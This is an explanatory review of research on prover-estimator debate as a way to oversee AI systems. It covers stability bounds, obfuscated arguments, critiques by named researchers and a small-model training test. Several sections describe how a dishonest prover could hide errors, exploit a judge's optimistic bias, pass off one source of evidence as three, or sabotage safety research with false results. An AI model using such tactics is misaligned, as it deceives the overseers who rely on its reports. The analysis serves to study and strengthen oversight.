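With ten subclaims per round, ρ = 2, two rounds of splitting and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 quadrillion times n, ignoring a constant factor. With a majority of three true subclaims, ρ is 1.5, and it falls to about 700 million times n. These are upper limits from a proof, so a trained estimator might need far less, but they don't show that the method is computationally feasible with real models.

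Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If a critic picks a subclaim at random each round, it reaches a single hidden error about once in q^d debates, or once in 100,000 with ten subclaims (q) and five rounds (d). Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, which is 32 for five rounds if ρ is 2. When all the subclaims have to be true, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears.

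Arguments that combine a lot of evidence are more likely to be stable, but they also tend to have many subclaims. In the earlier example of a majority vote among 99 published papers, ρ was only about 3.9, but there are 2⁹⁹ combinations of true and false, too many to list. A real estimator might manage with a short description, as in the ten-subclaim example, where exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The proof doesn't show when such a description would be good enough.

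## Objections to prover-estimator debate and its first training test

Prover-estimator debate lets an honest estimator doubt an argument without finding the error in it. A dishonest estimator can also doubt an argument that has no error, so the honest prover must find an argument that can withstand such doubt.

### A sound proof of 100 steps

Suppose a prover defends a true theorem with a proof of 100 correct steps. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right and treats its doubts as independent. By these estimates, the whole proof has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 37%, so the estimator can rate the theorem as probably false without contradicting itself. When the prover sends a step to the judge, the judge confirms it and the estimator loses only 0.01.

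Linked doubts can lower the theorem's probability more than independent ones. As with the ten subclaims earlier, the estimator can assume that exactly one step is wrong without saying which. It then still gives every step a 99% probability but gives the theorem 0%, so ρ, which measures how much small doubts can grow, is 100.

Setting ρ to 100 in the scoring rules would remove the incentive to lie. But even with only one round of splitting, the honest prover would be guaranteed only 1/10,000 of a point for being right. Such a small reward would be hard to detect in training when the judge's check can be worth almost a full point.

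A debate about a false theorem can look the same, because an honest estimator who can't find the one flawed step gives exactly these numbers. The judge would need about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of checking that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable. They think a judge should distrust any conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgments. This is reasonable if people judge the steps and are wrong about 1% of the time, since 37% is then roughly the right confidence in the proof. It makes less sense in mathematics, where a computer can check each step exactly. They suggest requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and keeping prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. For software,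 the prover can supply enough tests that the code still looks correct even if the estimator doubts any one of them.

A critic who floods a debate with objections uses up the proposer's space to reply. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to defend only one step, but it must first find an argument whose conclusion still holds when there are small doubts about every step at once.

### Voting on independent evidence

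In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making arguments stable by supporting each basic claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The method follows John von Neumann's way of building reliable computers from unreliable parts.

Suppose each step of the 100-step proof has three pieces of evidence, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 100 steps hold rises from 37% to about 97%. With five pieces per step, it is about 99.9%.

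These figures assume that the pieces fail independently. If all three come from the same textbook, one misprint could make them all fail, and the chance is back to 37%. The protocol cannot check for independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent, and leave open how often debaters can find independent evidence in practice.

A correction to the theory then weakened the remedy. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that three new co-authors had found and fixed an error in the first version of their main theorem. The original definition of stability limited the estimator's doubt about each subclaim given the answers to the others, while the corrected one limits the overall doubt about each subclaim, regardless of how the doubts are linked.

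Voting doesn't make the 100-step proof stable under the corrected definition. The estimator can pick one step at random and assume that a random two of its three pieces of evidence are wrong. The proof is then certain to fail, although each of the 300 pieces is wrong with probability only 1/100 × 2/3 = 1/150, or about 0.7%. This is less than the 1% doubt the estimator needed without voting. The revised paper leaves out the voting construction, though it still gives majority votes as examples of stable arguments when the conclusion itself depends on the weight of the evidence.

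The designers could restore the benefit of voting by making the estimator treat the pieces as independent. To place 1% doubt on a step, the estimator would then have to place about 6% doubt on each piece, a larger error that the prover could expose. But the method's safety would depend on the pieces really being independent.

Suppose a prover cites three tests of the same blood sample, and there is a 10% chance that contamination has made all three wrong. An honest estimator gives each test, and the conclusion, a 90% chance of being right. If the rules treat the tests as independent, these estimates imply 97.2% for the conclusion. The prover can then object that the estimator's 90% for the conclusion is too low and expect to gain, although every estimate was right. A dishonest prover could therefore benefit from presenting one source of evidence as three.

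### The same limit without a second debater

The need for stability doesn't come from having two debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the debaters with a single prover whom a weaker verifier questions. They look for methods that relativise, that is, methods that still work when part of the computation is a black box, such as a person whose judgments we can collect but whose reasoning we can't inspect.

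Chen and colleagues' main method works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The number of human judgments the verifier needs in the most efficient version is inversely proportional to that fraction, so a result that tolerates 5% wrong answers needs about a fifth as many as one that tolerates 1%. They also cite a proof that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

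Debate has a similar limit. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that a judge needs at least 80 human judgments to be right 90% of the time about an argument like the 100-step proof. A better scoring rule alone therefore could not let prover-estimator debate handle such arguments with only a few human judgments.

The limit might not hold if human judgment had a known mathematical structure. Chen and colleagues need only one query when the black box is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula. But Li and colleagues point out that using human judgment this way would essentially require reading the code that implements it, which they consider implausible.

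Debate still has an advantage over the single-prover method. Li and colleagues note that Chen's protocol needs an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, but a debater can break down claims as the debate proceeds.

### Whether the original problem is solved

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts.

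She saw two ways the problem might become manageable. One is that it rarely arises in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as Christiano's case of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated text. The model could identify a correct translation without having an argument that a person could follow.

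The other possibility is a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the RSA example, the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge each lemma in the proof about the primality test, but they have no similar way to tell which range of numbers contains a factor. If the protocol could detect this difference, a judge could trust the long proof about the test.

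Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked why Barnes thought the result changed so little. He asked whether she already believed that obfuscation threatened only completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win, or whether she thought the estimator would need too much computation to be practical. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is recognising the honest ones. She added that the new protocol doesn't solve her original examples.

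The protocol's rules support her on this. The proof about the primality test needs every lemma to be true, and the dishonest argument needs every range to be free of factors, so both are unstable and an estimator can defeat both. The protocol makes no use of the fact that the debaters could find a faulty lemma but not a hidden factor. It still achieves more than a judge who ignores every suspicious argument, because it can accept a stable argument without requiring the prover to write it out in full. Barnes called the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, a bit misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

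Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Barnes said a claim might lack a stable argument if errors can accumulate in it, as in a proof that needs every step. She added that stability trades off against compactness, since a stable argument is less useful if it is too long to explore. Irving said an argument must be both stable and compact, and the prover must know how to answer its own subclaims. Without that last condition, one could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always provides plenty of independent evidence. The argument would be stable, but the prover might not be able to answer the new questions.

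They also agreed that the experiments since 2020 had not settled the matter. Irving thought most were too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who look only for a statistically significant improvement need many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow.

Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in this case, which makes the question a demanding test of whether stable arguments exist.

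### What each side has to know

Training the prover and estimator separately could undermine the condition that the estimator has all the prover's knowledge, even if both start as copies of one model. If the prover learns a new way to hide errors and the estimator doesn't learn to recognise it, the prover can be rewarded for false claims.

The honest prover's task is also demanding. UK AISI, the institute where Pfau works, notes in its list of open problems that the prover needs accurate probabilities to know which subclaim to pursue. Suppose the estimator gives one true subclaim a probability of 95% and another 60%. The prover should pursue the second, which gains it 0.4, but if it misjudges its own evidence and pursues the first, it gains only 0.05.

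UK AISI also asks whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate drops. An estimator that spots a misleading phrase in the last subclaim can lower that subclaim's probability, but has no turn to warn the judge. Leaving out counterarguments protects the judge from a critic's rhetoric, but it also prevents the judge from hearing valid corrections.

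### Judges with a shared bias

The missing counterarguments matter more if the judge makes predictable mistakes. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the announcement, asked what would happen if people tended to believe claims with a positive tone and disbelieve negative ones. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can exploit the bias.

Suppose a prover falsely claims that a new safety method works. It splits the claim into two optimistic subclaims, both of which must be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which, and the judge would accept either. With ρ = 2 and one round of splitting, the estimator's main options are:

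| Estimator's choice | Estimate for the claim | Estimate for each subclaim | Source of the prover's gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0% | 50% | The judge accepts the chosen subclaim | 0.5 |
| Copy the judge on the subclaims only | 0% | 100% | The subclaims contradict the 0% | 0.5 |
| Endorse the whole claim | 100% | 100% | The opening reward | 0.25 |

The estimator loses least by endorsing the false claim. The prover then earns the same opening reward as it would for a true answer.

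Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of an argument. In this example, a judge who checked both subclaims would also reach the false conclusion, so the bias would make even the full process fail. Irving thought protocols could be made robust to some kinds of systematic error, but considered this a big problem that needs more work. He was particularly concerned about using these methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

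Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects scattered mistakes but not a bias that most of them share. Rephrasing might help if the bias depends on tone, since a neutral wording would remove the prover's advantage. But someone other than the prover would have to choose the wording.

### A training test with small models

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

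Most of the results come from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. The prover and estimator started as identical copies, but Guan and Hou trained them separately. A stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge, and the majority result of several checks settled each final claim.

Training lasted up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the stronger model's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. They rewarded it for exposing poor estimates and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers, and penalized it for moving too far from the original model.

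Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, fluctuated around 0.6. Its Brier score was never as bad as some of the values seen without training, but it didn't steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

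Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 iterations, but the estimates still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In the earlier sample debate, where the subclaims drifted off topic, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

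Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn through gradient-based training, and not merely the models' size. The estimator had direct feedback on whether subclaims were true, and the kind of claims it faced barely changed because the prover barely changed. Predicting whether the subclaims were true was therefore close to ordinary supervised learning. The estimator's failure at this suggests that it couldn't judge the claims, or that they were too incoherent to judge, before strategy became important.

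The prover's lack of progress is also weak evidence about incentives. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in 100 iterations, with a penalty that discouraged change. A prover that hardly changed can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, although Guan and Hou's abstract mentions strategies that do this. The accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret because they don't report what share of the subclaims was true. If it was 60%, an estimator that called everything true would have scored the same. They also don't report how often the debates led to the correct final answer.

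The rewards also differed from those in the theory. In the protocol, the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains, and the judge rules on only one claim per debate. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on its Brier score for subclaims that the stronger model had labelled. This should have made the estimator's task easier, so the failure is informative about these small models, but it doesn't test the protocol's scoring.

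Guan and Hou acknowledge most of the practical limits. The models were small, the debates were shallow, training did not directly reward coherent subclaims, and the checking model's verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou also built no arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment can't test whether the protocol handles obfuscation. When Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable model in a simpler form of debate, its proposer did improve, so gradient-based training can work for debate under some conditions.

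For the next attempt, Guan and Hou recommend starting with claims that a program can check exactly, selecting coherent breakdowns, and training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. They would train both models together and add hidden flaws only after these steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the estimator's probabilities from repeated samples, or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This could avoid one problem in Guan and Hou's experiment, where the estimator sometimes failed to write a valid probability.

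### What a safety case would need

In May 2025, a month before the protocol's announcement, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* described how a developer might use debate training to argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. It considers a system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. To show that the system's training goal is right, the argument needs a good debate game, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and assurance that training explores enough strategies.

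Prover-estimator debate partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. Its soundness is a reason to believe that a well-trained prover can't gain by hiding errors. But the developer would also have to show that the research questions usually have stable arguments that the prover can find. If they don't, the prover gets little reward for correct answers, and training does little to favour them.

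The biased-judge example shows why good human input is a separate requirement in the sketch. Even a perfectly trained prover and estimator would converge on whatever the judge can be led to believe. Exploration is another problem, because an equilibrium guarantee does not cover a model that never tries the better strategies. Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training, so even a sound protocol could not have made it honest.

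The sketch also relies on continued training during deployment and limits its conclusion to low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does serious harm. These conditions suit prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee holds only on average. If the guarantee allows errors on up to 5% of questions, a system that answers 10,000 questions could get nearly 500 wrong. In low-stakes work, developers may have time to find such errors and train them away, but a single wrong answer about whether a powerful system is safe to release could do serious harm.

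Accurate answers would not rule out the hidden slant that Holland and colleagues describe either, so a developer who relied on the safety case would also need to limit what the prover can convey through its choice of subclaims.
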